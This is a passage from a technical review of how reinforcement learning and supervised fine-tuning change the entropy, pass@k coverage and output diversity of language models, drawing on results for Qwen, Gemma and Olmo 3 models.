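|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.37 | 10.0% | 20.4% | 13.2% |
| Plain GRPO | 0.018 | 31.4% | 45.0% | 21.1% |
| Adaptive bonus, target 0.366 | 0.31 | 34.0% | 45.4% | 18.0% |
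| Clip-Higher | 0.54 | 33.3% | 44.0% | 18.6% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.21 | 32.0% | 45.0% | 19.5% |
| KL-Cov | 0.20 | 34.0% | 43.5% | 19.2% |
| Positive-advantage reweighting, target 0.2 | 0.19 | 34.4% | 45.7% | 19.4% |
| Larger advantages at high entropy | 0.017 | 31.1% | 45.5% | 20.5% |

Cui's curve, if drawn through the starting point and the end of the plain GRPO run, would predict an AIME accuracy of about 14% at an entropy of 0.31, but the adaptive run reached 34%. A model can therefore become much more accurate without a lasting fall in average entropy, and the curve describes what happens when nobody intervenes to keep entropy up. However, entropy may have fallen where the model used to choose wrong answers and risen in its phrasing, with the two changes offsetting each other in the average.

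The same table gives little reason to expect large gains from high entropy. The improvement on AIME 2024 is less than one problem out of 30. On AMC 2023, another mathematics competition, the adaptive run scored 68.5%, compared with 75.4% for plain GRPO. Across all 19 training variants in the study, entropy ranged from 0.015 to 0.88, but average mathematics accuracy stayed between 42.2% and 45.7%, and the run with the second-best average had almost no entropy left.

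The rank correlation between entropy and accuracy during training also depended on the benchmark. It was strongly negative for programming (−0.89), moderately positive for instruction following (0.63) and AIME 2024 (0.42), and close to zero for the other four mathematics sets.

Smaller training sets led to lower entropy. With one exception, sets of similar problems also led to lower entropy than random sets of the same size. But a model trained on 616 problems scored about as well as one trained on 17,000.

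### The strongest results for Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

The case for preserving entropy looks better in a larger model. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a page in the documentation of an open-source training library, describes Cui and colleagues' methods and gives their results for Qwen2.5-32B on seven mathematics benchmarks. The average score was 45.8% with plain GRPO, 47.2% with Clip-Higher, 50.3% with Clip-Cov and 52.2% with KL-Cov. (The individual scores for plain GRPO and KL-Cov average 45.2% and 51.6%, but the gap is the same.) Scores improved most on the hardest tests, where KL-Cov reached 36.8% on AIME 2024 and 30.8% on AIME 2025, compared with 21.8% and 16.2% for plain GRPO. When entropy had levelled off under plain GRPO, it was still more than ten times higher under KL-Cov.

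For Qwen2.5-7B, the average rose only from 38.6% to 40.6%. Other teams' results at that size and below are mixed. In Jin and colleagues' runs, Clip-Cov matched plain GRPO on mathematics and KL-Cov fell slightly behind. Yu and colleagues found KL-Cov four points ahead of GRPO in a 7B model and one point behind in a 3B model. Neither team trained a 32B model, so the large gain at that size still needs to be replicated independently.

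Verma is more enthusiastic about Clip-Cov, but on weaker evidence. The fourth version of the search agent used Clip-Higher, and entropy still collapsed, but later. The fifth combined Clip-Cov with an upper bound of 0.28. Entropy fluctuated, settled at around 0.73, then drifted down to about 0.64 by step 750. Verma initially called 0.73 an equilibrium but corrected this when the later data came in.

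The fifth version scored best of the five, but it is unclear how much Clip-Cov contributed. That version's entropy was nearly four times the first version's starting level, so something had raised entropy, not just preserved it. Accuracy on two question sets also rose by 8.4 and 5.6 points between steps 500 and 750, while entropy was slowly falling. But those scores came from about 36 questions per set, and Verma gives a margin of error of 16 points for that sample size.

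### What the average hides

Yu and colleagues compared six training methods on Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, with one run per method and size. One method, a GRPO variant called GTPO, drove entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training. The smaller model trained with GTPO still solved 61.0% of the competition problems in the MATH500 benchmark, and the larger solved 71.0%. With plain GRPO, the models solved 63.8% and 71.8%. Before training, they solved 48.6% and 36.0%.

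GTPO's lack of entropy showed when it had many attempts at each problem. With 64 attempts, it solved 85.6% and 89.6% of problems at the two sizes, the lowest of the reported scores, while GRPO solved 93.0% at both. GTPO also kept the fewest distinct solution strategies. As in Park and colleagues' experiments, entropy was a poor predictor of single-attempt accuracy but was more informative about what could be solved in many attempts.

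A Clip-Cov run on the 7-billion-parameter model failed in a different way. Its MATH500 accuracy fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000 and never recovered. (A table in the same paper gives 72.8% for the step-3,600 checkpoint, so the starting accuracy is uncertain.) Responses grew until they hit the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. A group in which every rollout fails has no effect on training, so a model that fails almost everywhere gets very little signal to help it recover. Clip-Cov rarely acted in this period either. Response length and the share of properly formatted answers would reveal this failure directly, whatever the average entropy.

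To explain why the average is ambiguous, Yu and colleagues split the entropy of complete responses into three parts:

$$H(y) = H(R) + p_+\,H(y \mid \text{correct}) + p_-\,H(y \mid \text{wrong})$$

$H(R)$ is the uncertainty about whether the response will be correct, and $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the probabilities of a correct and a wrong response. The earlier model had two correct answers at 70% and 10% and a wrong one at 20%. Its three parts are 0.50, 0.30 and 0, which add up to 0.80 nats.

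If training eliminates the wrong answer and keeps the 7-to-1 ratio between the correct ones, entropy falls to 0.38. If it instead eliminates the rare correct answer and leaves the wrong one at 20%, entropy falls only to 0.50. The second model has more entropy, although it is less accurate and has lost one of the correct answers.

The average token entropy reported in training logs can also fall just because the model makes fewer mistakes. Yu and colleagues found that wrong responses had higher token entropy than correct ones in all 12 trained models. The difference remained when they compared responses to the same questions, though in two models it was too small to be conclusive. If correct responses average 0.2 nats per token and wrong ones 0.4, raising accuracy from 30% to 80% lowers the overall average from 0.34 to 0.24, even if neither kind of response has changed.

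### When a falling curve is a warning

Average entropy is most useful when tracked alongside the reward within a single run. If entropy falls while the reward rises, the model may just be dropping wrong answers. If entropy keeps falling after the reward has stopped rising, and the developer has reason to think the model can score higher, the rollouts may have become too alike for the model to learn anything new from them.

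Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Long-MDR*, turned this into a rule for training an agent that searches the web and inspects images. They count a run as collapsed only when entropy keeps falling while reward plateaus. They then go back to the last checkpoint before the collapse and resume training with a stronger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate. They don't use the stronger bonus from the start because the agent already explores a great deal early in training, and more pressure to explore could interfere with learning from its first successes. The evidence that the restart itself helps is limited, because they scored the resumed run with a budget of 75 search steps, which may account for some of its improvement.

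A method can seem to delay collapse only because it learns more slowly, so *Headroom-Drift Replay* (2026) recommends comparing runs at the same training score instead of the same step. Comparing entropy across tasks is even less reliable. Verma recorded values up to 3.84 in one family of healthy runs and around 0.8 in another.

Other measurements can give an earlier or clearer warning. In some of Verma's failed runs, the number of searches per question became erratic about 15 steps before the reward fell. For reasoning models, the most direct check is to sample many correct solutions and count the different strategies they use, as Yu and colleagues did. This takes far more work than reading a number from the training log, but it can distinguish a model that has stopped making mistakes from one that has lost a correct way of solving the problem.

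## Does reinforcement learning reduce the number of problems a model can solve in many attempts?

Take a test with two problems. A base model solves one of them half the time and the other 2% of the time. After reinforcement learning, the same model solves the first 95% of the time and the second 0.01% of the time. Averaged over the two problems, pass@k looks like this:

| Attempts per problem | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
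|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 26% | 51% | 64% | 86% | 99.7% |
| Trained model | 48% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 51% |

The trained model does far better with one attempt, but the base model is ahead from four attempts on, because each retry gives it a real chance of solving the hard problem. Zhou calls this reversal pass@k inversion.

The trained model could still solve the hard problem, but would need about 7,000 attempts for an even chance of doing so. With unlimited attempts, both models would solve every problem. Saying that a model "can" solve a problem therefore always means that it can do so within some number of attempts, and part of the dispute over reinforcement learning comes from people leaving that number out.

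### Where the curves cross

In April 2025, Yue, Chen and colleagues started the dispute with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, which compared models before and after RLVR. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B on six mathematics benchmarks. They also tested two models on programming and one on mathematics problems with pictures. They allowed up to 128 attempts per problem on some tests and up to 1,024 on others.

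The trained models solved more problems than their base models with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32B base model solved about 9 percentage points more problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. One base model overtook its trained version despite starting nearly 30 points behind.

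Success rates on individual problems show the same pattern as the two-problem example. After training, a 7B model had a success rate near 100% on more Minerva problems and a rate of 10% or 20% on fewer, but it also had a rate of zero on more. The base model solved, at least once, nearly every AIME 2024 problem that the trained model solved.

Later experiments with small models support this. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports that GRPO's lead shrinks as the number of attempts increases, until the base model matches or passes it. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identified 29 grade-school math problems that a 1.5B model got wrong before training when always choosing the most likely token, but got right after training. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 random samples. However, these problems were fairly easy for it, with an average success rate of 23.5% per sample.

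Yue and colleagues also checked whether some detail of the training could explain the result. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar curves. Sampling 32 rollouts per prompt instead of 8 helped slightly. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower, which is surprising because the penalty is meant to keep the model near its starting point. They then raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. Its coverage improved a little but stayed below the base model's, so lower entropy explains only part of the lost coverage.

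By contrast, a distilled model solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. The model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, was fine-tuned on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can add reasoning patterns that RLVR did not. That seems right for this model, but the result doesn't show where the patterns originally came from, since DeepSeek-R1 was itself trained with large-scale reinforcement learning.

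### How a model loses a rare solution

If a model solves a problem 1% of the time and GRPO samples rollouts in groups of eight, 92% of the groups for that problem contain no correct rollout and so have no direct effect on training. Even if the problem appears ten times during training, there is a 45% chance that the model never samples a correct solution.

Meanwhile, updates from other prompts keep changing the weights that all prompts share, making the model more certain of its usual approaches. Zhou argues that this is how rare solutions disappear. Before the model is ever rewarded for the right answer to the hard problem, it becomes less likely to produce that answer, even though training never rewards a wrong one.

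GRPO strongly rewards a rollout that is the only correct one in its group, so on average a problem's own updates favour its rare solution. On this account, the harm must come from something other than those updates, and it should be concentrated on what Zhou calls boundary prompts. The base model solves these in less than 10% of single attempts but has more than a 40% chance of solving them at least once in 256. Its success rate per attempt is therefore between about 0.2% and 10%.

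Zhou tested the idea with a change to GRPO called per-problem base anchoring. For each training problem, the frozen base model writes eight solutions. If at least one is correct, training proceeds as usual. If none is, the usual loss for that problem gives way to a KL penalty that holds the model near the base model's distribution. About 70% of prompts got this protection. Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, three times with each method:

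| Omni-MATH test set | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 39.2% | 57.8% | 69.1% |
| GRPO | 25.1% | 49.6% | 60.8% | 68.3% |
| GRPO with anchoring | 29.0% | 58.0% | 67.9% | 73.0% |

Anchoring helped at every number of attempts, and in all three runs. The inversion itself is barely visible here, since plain GRPO ended only 0.8 points below the base model at 256 attempts, about the size of the variation between runs. The average hides larger movements in both directions. On a diagnostic set of 3,000 prompts, plain GRPO lost 654 boundary prompts that the base model had solved, and the anchored version lost 91. (These counts need some caution. An appendix table gives only 201 lost prompts for all difficulty levels together, and that total can't be right if it covers the same prompts as the 654.)

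Simpler remedies worked less well, though Zhou ran each of them only once. A KL penalty on all prompts raised pass@256 to 70.3% but lowered pass@1 to 23.8%, and an entropy bonus gave 70.8% and 22.9%. Protecting a random 70% of prompts had little effect. Leaving the protected prompts out of training did better overall than any of these, with 70.5% and 26.7%. So part of the benefit comes from not training on problems that the model almost never solves, and the rest from limiting how much the model changes on them.

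Another of these controls was stopping training early. By step 300 of 1,000, plain GRPO had already reached its final pass@1 of 25.0%, and its pass@256 was still 70.2%. The last 700 steps lowered pass@256 by about two points without improving pass@1.

Yuan and colleagues (2026) found the same thing on a larger scale in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through a mathematics training set. Between the fifth pass and the last, average pass@1 on two difficult benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

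Their explanation starts from how quickly pass@256 saturates. A problem with one success in eight rollouts has an estimated success rate of 12.5%, and at that rate 256 attempts are practically certain to include a correct one. Further training on the problem can't raise its pass@256, but it can still narrow the model. They conclude that most RLVR updates are useless for coverage. This goes a little too far, because the true success rate may be well below 12.5%. A problem with a true rate of 1% produces a success in about one of every 13 groups of eight rollouts, and its pass@256 is only 92%. Reinforcing that success raises the problem's pass@256 and makes the solution less likely to disappear later.

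Yuan and colleagues also trained only on problems with no correct rollout, which raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Under GRPO, groups of rollouts that all fail would have no effect. In Yuan's method, a wrong answer scores −1 regardless of the rest of its group, so training on these groups still makes the sampled wrong answers less likely and frees probability for other answers. Both this method and Zhou's remedy counteract the drift on hard problems, although they seem opposed, since Zhou's protects very similar problems from training. Under plain GRPO, updates from easier problems determine how the model changes on the hard ones.

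### Lucky guesses

A verifier for mathematics usually checks only the final answer. Given enough attempts, a model may reach the correct answer through faulty reasoning, and a model with more varied outputs will do so more often. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve 23% of the problems in 256 attempts and 64% in 1,024. On a multiple-choice test with four options, 16 random guesses per question would solve 99% of the questions.

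*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu et al., 2025) argues that base models appear to do better over many attempts because they sometimes reach correct answers through flawed reasoning. It proposes a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought (CoT), the model's written reasoning, are correct. Another language model judges the reasoning, and the researchers checked its reliability by hand. On this measure, a 32B model trained with DAPO beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

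They also explain why a reward for answers alone can improve reasoning. Suppose half of a model's solutions use sound reasoning and reach the right answer 90% of the time, while the other half use unsound reasoning and reach it 30% of the time. The average reward is 0.6 and its standard deviation is 0.49. Sound solutions have an average advantage of $(0.9-0.6)/0.49 = 0.61$, and unsound ones have −0.61. Training therefore favours sound reasoning even though the verifier checks only the answer. The argument covers one prompt at a time and assumes that the model already reasons soundly on it some of the time, so updates from other prompts could still cause losses.

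To check whether lucky guesses explained the inversion, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, they found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems from the base model and 23 of 25 from the trained model. On AIME 2024, the counts were five of six and four of six. With enough attempts, the base model also overtook the trained model in programming, where a program has to pass a set of tests and guessing hardly ever works.

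These checks make it unlikely that guessing explains everything, but they cover few of the difficult problems where guessing would matter most. An automatic judge can check far more, but its mistakes also add up, because one wrongly approved solution among 1,024 is enough to count a problem as solved. I can't confidently favor either set of results. The safest conclusion is that large-k scores on tests with short answers overstate what base models can do, by an amount that differs from test to test.

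### Counting only reliable solutions

Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, suggest a way around the problem that doesn't require judging the reasoning. Their measure, Cover@τ, is the share of problems that a model solves with a success rate of at least $\tau$:

$$G(\tau) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\{p_i \ge \tau\}$$

Here $T$ is the number of problems and $p_i$ is the success rate on problem $i$. In the two-problem example, the base model covers both problems at a threshold of 1%, one at 10% and neither at 80%. The trained model covers one problem at all three thresholds.

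Pass@k turns out to be a weighted average of this curve:

$$\text{pass@}k = \int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\, G(\tau)\, d\tau$$

Pass@$k$ is a weighted average, over thresholds from 0 to 1, of the share of problems a model solves with a per-attempt probability above each threshold. At $k = 1$, all thresholds have equal weight. At $k = 256$, thresholds below 1% have 92% of the weight, so pass@256 depends almost entirely on whether a model solves a problem at all and hardly on how often.

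The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on procedurally generated mathematics tasks and tested it on harder or different versions of them. On a set of probability questions, the starting model did best at large k and at thresholds below 1%, but its coverage was much lower at a threshold of 2.5%. In a related test set, every answer was one of only 30 possible values, and the starting model eventually "solved" every problem. Averaged over five tasks, the starting model covered 14.9% of problems at a threshold of 20% and 1.1% at a threshold of 80%. GRPO raised these figures to 22.7% and 12.0%, and KL-Cov, a method for keeping entropy up, raised them to 33.6% and 23.3%.

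Cover@τ is the better measure for someone who will ask a model once and use the answer, but it is less suitable when a program can check every attempt. At a threshold of 20%, a problem that the model solves in 2% of attempts counts as unsolved, yet 256 checked attempts would almost certainly include a correct solution. Rare successes also matter for further training, because reinforcement learning builds on them. A high threshold excludes lucky guesses, but it also excludes the rare sound solutions that Zhou is trying to preserve.

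### Longer and harder training

The best-known case that reinforcement learning expands the set of problems a model can solve is *ProRL* (2025), by Liu, Diao and colleagues, who trained for much longer than usual. According to Wen and colleagues, Liu's team suspected that earlier experiments had stayed within one domain, such as mathematics, and had stopped before real exploration could begin. The team reported new reasoning patterns after prolonged training, with gains mainly on tasks where the starting model did poorly, but also acknowledged losses in pass@k.

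*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of why the length of training might matter. Early in training, the model mostly samples options that are already likely, and the successful ones become more likely. Once one of these is close to certain, its probability stops growing, and a rarer but better option can overtake it.

For example, suppose a model can begin a proof in three ways. It picks a decent approach 50% of the time, a useless one 49% of the time, and an excellent one 1% of the time. The decent approach succeeds in 60% of cases and the excellent one in 90%. At first, the decent approach's logit rises about 25 times as fast as the excellent one's, because the model samples it much more often. Once the model stops choosing the useless approach, the average success rate is about 60%, so the decent approach has almost no advantage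 left. The excellent one has an advantage of 0.3 and starts to catch up.

The second stage occurs only if some option is better than the one the model currently samples most. If two approaches both always succeed, training does not move the model back toward the rarer one. The model must also keep sampling the better option during the first stage, which is uncertain if that option's probability is 1% or lower. Longer training can therefore increase the number of problems a model can solve in some cases and reduce it in others, as in the runs that continued past their best pass@256.

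The training data also affects coverage. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, pretrained a small network to classify handwritten digits, using data in which some digits were rare, then applied GRPO. Coverage shrank when the GRPO data was mostly common digits or an even mixture. When the data was mostly rare digits, coverage rose at first, then fell as the network forgot the common ones. A network that started from random weights had no such loss.

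They propose the same explanation for language models. In an unfamiliar domain, the model has little to forget, so gains on hard problems raise pass@k. In mathematics, the base model can already solve many problems, and forgetting how to solve some of them can outweigh the gains.

A more direct approach is to supply solutions that the model can't find. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, first measure how many attempts a model needs for each training problem. They choose ten problems that it solves only after more than 32 attempts and ten that it doesn't solve in 256, preferring those closest to each cutoff. The model trains on a teacher's worked solutions to these 20 problems, then with ordinary GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. They repeat the whole procedure for a total of three rounds.

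Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, training that used at most 60 worked solutions raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while plain RLVR lowered it by 0.5. But the solutions came from outside the model, so the experiment fits the finding on distillation and can't show that reinforcement learning expands coverage by itself.

### Gains and losses from the same training

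Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) help to reconcile these results in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, because they trained two models on the same 48,000 mathematics problems and measured coverage on very different tasks. The models were Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, the second of which had already been through post-training. Each answered every test problem 1,024 times, before and after 200 steps of GRPO.

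| pass@1024 | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 97.8% | 96.6% | 94.8% | 94.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 90.0% | 83.3% | 80.0% | 76.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 76.7% | 83.3% | 66.7% | 60.0% |
| CodeContests (programming) | 63.1% | 63.7% | 55.7% | 54.9% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 100% | 97.5% | 97.0% | 97.5% |
| BoxNet (puzzles) | 34.0% | 51.0% | 16.0% | 30.0% |

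Mathematics coverage fell in five of six comparisons, even though pass@1 rose in all six. Coverage rose sharply on BoxNet, where both models had started with low coverage. Gemma showed the reverse of pass@k inversion on BoxNet, as its pass@1 fell from 9.1% to 7.3% while its pass@1024 nearly doubled.

Several of the smaller differences mean little. Each of Qwen's two AIME results depends on two of the 30 problems. On AIME 2024, the base model had solved one of the two "lost" problems three times in 1,024 attempts and the other only once. If its true success rate on the latter is one in 1,024, another 1,024 attempts by the base model would have a 37% chance of missing the problem entirely. Qwen's perfect score on GPQA-Diamond also means little, because the test is multiple-choice and a model can eventually guess the right option. The 97.5% score after training is more informative, because it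 means the model chose a wrong option more than a thousand times in a row on a few questions.

The BoxNet gain is too large to dismiss in this way, and so are some of the losses on individual problems. Cheng and colleagues trained another version of Qwen on mathematics and programming together. Its pass@1 on CodeContests rose from 19.7% to 31.6%, but it failed on 22 problems that the base model had solved, while solving 12 that the base model had not. One of the 22 asks for the sum of the differences between all pairs of up to 100,000 numbers. The base model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, and one of its correct programs sorted the numbers first. After training, all 1,024 programs were too slow.

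That is hard to square with an account in which only rare solutions are at risk, since a success rate of 37% would put a correct solution in nearly every group of eight. The problem wasn't in the training set, however, so nothing protected its solution at any success rate. Cheng and colleagues explain such cases by assuming that a model first chooses a strategy and then carries it out, and that preferences for strategies carry over between similar problems. In the simplest version of their model, with one training problem $x$, a new problem $x'$ and two strategies A and B, the odds of A over B change according to

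$$\frac{\text{odds}_{\text{after}}(x')}{\text{odds}_{\text{before}}(x')} = \left(\frac{\text{odds}_{\text{after}}(x)}{\text{odds}_{\text{before}}(x)}\right)^{c}$$

where $c$ measures how similar the two problems look to the model. Suppose training makes A's odds 100 times higher on the training problem, and $c$ is 0.5. On the new problem, A's odds then become 10 times higher. If only A works there and the model used it 2% of the time, its success rate rises to 17%. If only B works and the model used *that* 2% of the time, its success rate falls to 0.2% and its pass@256 from 99% to 41%.

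The same training can thus increase the number of problems a model can solve in many attempts on one test and reduce it on another, without adding any new strategies. The direction depends on which strategies the training problems reward and whether the test problems need the same ones. It also depends on the model's starting point. A model that already solves 98% of a test in 1,024 attempts can gain at most two percentage points on that test, but its score can fall by much more. With current training methods, reinforcement learning often reduces the number of problems a model can solve in many attempts, particularly in mathematics, but it does not always do so. The evidence comes mostly from models with at most 32 billion parameters, and from training runs much smaller than those of the leading companies.

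### New strategies, or ones that nobody had sampled?

To see whether the strategies themselves change, Cheng and colleagues compared 16 responses from Qwen3-14B-Base with 16 from the version trained on mathematics for each of 240 questions from six benchmarks. A language model described the main strategy of each response, then grouped the descriptions without information about which model had produced each response. Responses that differed only in notation, wording or mistakes counted as the same strategy.

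The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, with declines on all six benchmarks. The drop was largest in programming, which the training data didn't include. On one programming question, the base model's 16 responses used three strategies, while the trained model's 16 responses all used binary search, which finds a value in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the list.

Yet 487 of the trained model's 3,840 responses (12.7%) used a strategy that didn't occur among the base model's 16 responses to the same question. The base model may also use some of these strategies, since 16 samples are far too few to show that it never does. A strategy that it uses 5% of the time is missing from 16 samples 44% of the time, and one that it uses 2% of the time is missing 72% of the time. If training makes such a strategy dominant, most of the trained model's responses to that question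 will seem new.

A second batch of 16 base responses would also contain some strategies missing from the first. As a rule of thumb, the chance that the next response uses a new strategy is about equal to the share of responses so far whose strategy occurred only once. If that share is one in 16, about 6% of further responses from the base model would count as new by the same test. The 12.7% should be compared with that 6% rather than with zero.

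In one example, which asked about finding two patterns close together in a text, all 16 of the base model's responses compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's responses used binary search. The base model had already used binary search in half of its responses to the other programming question, so training only had to make it more likely to try the method here.

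## At which stage of training do chat models lose the most variety?

A chat model may lose most of its variety before reinforcement learning, which is usually the last stage of training. In Olmo 3, the model family that Karouzos and colleagues followed through every stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on text from other models removed far more variety than reinforcement learning did.

The right remedy depends on the stage at which variety is lost. An entropy bonus can slow further narrowing during reinforcement learning, but it does little to bring back answers the model stopped giving during supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Much SFT data comes from other models, so a student model can inherit its teacher's narrowness before reinforcement learning begins.

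### Why suspicion fell on human feedback

Researchers suspected early on that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model supplies the reward, reduced variety. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared RLHF models with SFT models, all built on Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. The models summarised Reddit posts and followed instructions, giving 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. The RLHF models performed better on unfamiliar kinds of input, but their responses to a single prompt were much more alike.

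This comparison starts after SFT, so it can't show how much variety SFT had already removed. The instruction-following SFT model was also trained on answers written by OpenAI's text-davinci-003. That model had been trained with RLHF, according to *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a forum post from the AI safety company Conjecture. The "SFT only" model may therefore have inherited some of an RLHF model's tendencies.

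Conjecture also found that text-davinci-002, an older OpenAI model that had gone through supervised fine-tuning but not RLHF, gave overconfident, repetitive outputs more often than text-davinci-003 did. This was early evidence that RLHF is not the only cause of lost variety.

### Three routes from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, all descended from one base model. The Think versions reason before answering and the Instruct versions answer directly, and both went through all three stages of post-training. The six RL-Zero versions were post-trained only with reinforcement learning, with rewards for mathematics, code, instruction following or a general mixture.

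Each version wrote 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks, which ranged from arithmetic and programming to stories and contested political questions. The researchers removed the reasoning and measured only the final answers. The table gives the average change in semantic diversity across the tasks at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Line | SFT | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
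|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct went through the same three kinds of training but lost their variety at different points, so the training method alone can't explain the loss.

The Instruct row hides a useful detail. Its SFT started from the Think model that had already been through SFT, not from the base model. Diversity had therefore dropped to 38% of the base level, and a second round of SFT, on different data, brought it back up to 62%. The same method narrowed the model in one case and widened it in the other, which is probably the best evidence in the study that the data matters. (On two tasks, the instruction-following test IFEval and a set of real user requests called WildBench, the second round narrowed the model further.)

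Preference training then removed 23 points from Instruct but only 4 from Think. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that Think had little variety left to lose. Once both responses in a pair are about equally typical for a model, preference training has little contrast to learn from. The two lines also used somewhat different preference data, so this explanation remains a guess.

Reinforcement learning had a small effect on average, but on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, it lowered the Instruct model's diversity by 37 points, after preference training had raised it by 21.

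Most of the RL-Zero models hadn't changed much from the base model, which makes their 93% less impressive. On GSM8K, their first attempts were right 50% to 61% of the time, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the finished Think model. On creative writing, an automatic judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. One exception is a longer run on code, which raised single-attempt accuracy on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from 1.6% to 66.5% while overall diversity stayed slightly above the base level. However, its correct programs were about as alike as those of the other two lines.

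These averages are compatible with the drop in coverage that other researchers found after reinforcement learning. Sixteen samples are enough to show that a model's typical answers have become more alike, but too few to show that it has lost a solution that used to appear once in a thousand attempts.

### What a student inherits from its teachers

In SFT, a perfect student would learn the same distribution as its teachers. Think's examples came from only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, which Karouzos and colleagues describe as having related training. Instruct's second round drew on more sources, including three generations of OpenAI models.

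A small calculation shows why the number of teachers could matter. Suppose there are ten good ways to answer a question and the base model uses them equally often. Each teacher uses its favourite 90% of the time and splits the remaining 10% evenly among the other nine. The student copies an equal mixture of its teachers.

| Teachers | Chance that two of the student's answers differ |
|---|---|
| Two with the same favourite | 19% |
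| Two with different favourites | 58% |
| Ten with ten different favourites | 90% |

The base model's figure is also 90%, so ten narrow teachers can produce a student as varied as the base model if their tendencies differ. A student trained on two teachers with similar tendencies is hardly more varied than a student trained on one.

This account fits the Think result, but nobody has tested it by changing only the number of teachers. The two SFT datasets also differ in their tasks and in whether the examples include reasoning. Karouzos and colleagues claim only that diversity loss varies with the composition of the data, and they leave direct tests to future work. They still advise developers who value variety not to rely on one or two teachers. The advice is sensible, but their table suggests it won't be enough. Instruct had the broader data and still ended with slightly less variety than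 Think, because preference training removed the variety that the second round of SFT had restored.

The ranking of the stages also comes from one model family at one size, with each model trained only once. Other companies use different data in each stage and rarely publish it. Larger models may lose more variety, since *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* reports that the narrowing caused by SFT gets worse with scale. The 62% therefore reflects how Olmo 3 Think was trained, and a model with human-written SFT data and aggressive preference training could show the opposite order.

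### Answering without visible reasoning

Karouzos and colleagues tested whether the Think models repeat the same answer because they write out their reasoning first, rather than because the models themselves are narrow. They inserted an empty reasoning section, so that the model had to answer at once. If the reasoning caused the sameness, the answers should have become more varied.

Across 12 of the 15 tasks, the finished Think model's semantic diversity averaged 0.118 both with and without reasoning. Without reasoning, accuracy fell from 93% to 75% on GSM8K and from 88% to 56% on HumanEval. This suggests that supervised fine-tuning had changed which answers the model's weights make likely, and that reasoning mainly helps the model get those answers right.

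The paper's text goes further and reports no recovery of diversity for any task at any stage. Its own results for summarisation contradict this:

| Summarisation task | Diversity, base model | Think | Think without reasoning | Win rate, Think | Win rate without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR (Reddit posts) | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 | 38% | 13% |
| CNN/DailyMail (news) | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 | 98% | 50% |
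| XSum (news) | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 | 96% | 74% |

The win rate is how often an automatic judge preferred the model's summary to a reference summary. Diversity roughly doubled, so "no recovery" is too strong, but quality fell sharply on all three tasks, and much of the new variety may consist of bad summaries. An empty reasoning section is also an unfamiliar input for a Think model, which could make its output erratic. The experiment therefore doesn't give developers an easy way to recover good variety.

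### Removed errors and lost solutions

Wrong answers raise measured diversity, just as they raise entropy, so part of the loss may be harmless.

Suppose a base model solves a problem half the time and uses two correct methods equally often. The distance between two solutions is 0 if they use the same correct method, 0.2 if they use different correct methods, and 0.4 if either one is wrong. Two random responses are both correct a quarter of the time, and they then use different methods half the time. The average distance is

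$$\tfrac14 \times \tfrac12 \times 0.2 + \tfrac34 \times 0.4 = 0.325$$

After training, the model always answers correctly and still uses both methods equally often, so the average distance is now $\tfrac12 \times 0.2 = 0.10$. Diversity has fallen by 69%, entirely because the errors are gone. Diversity among correct answers has stayed at 0.10.

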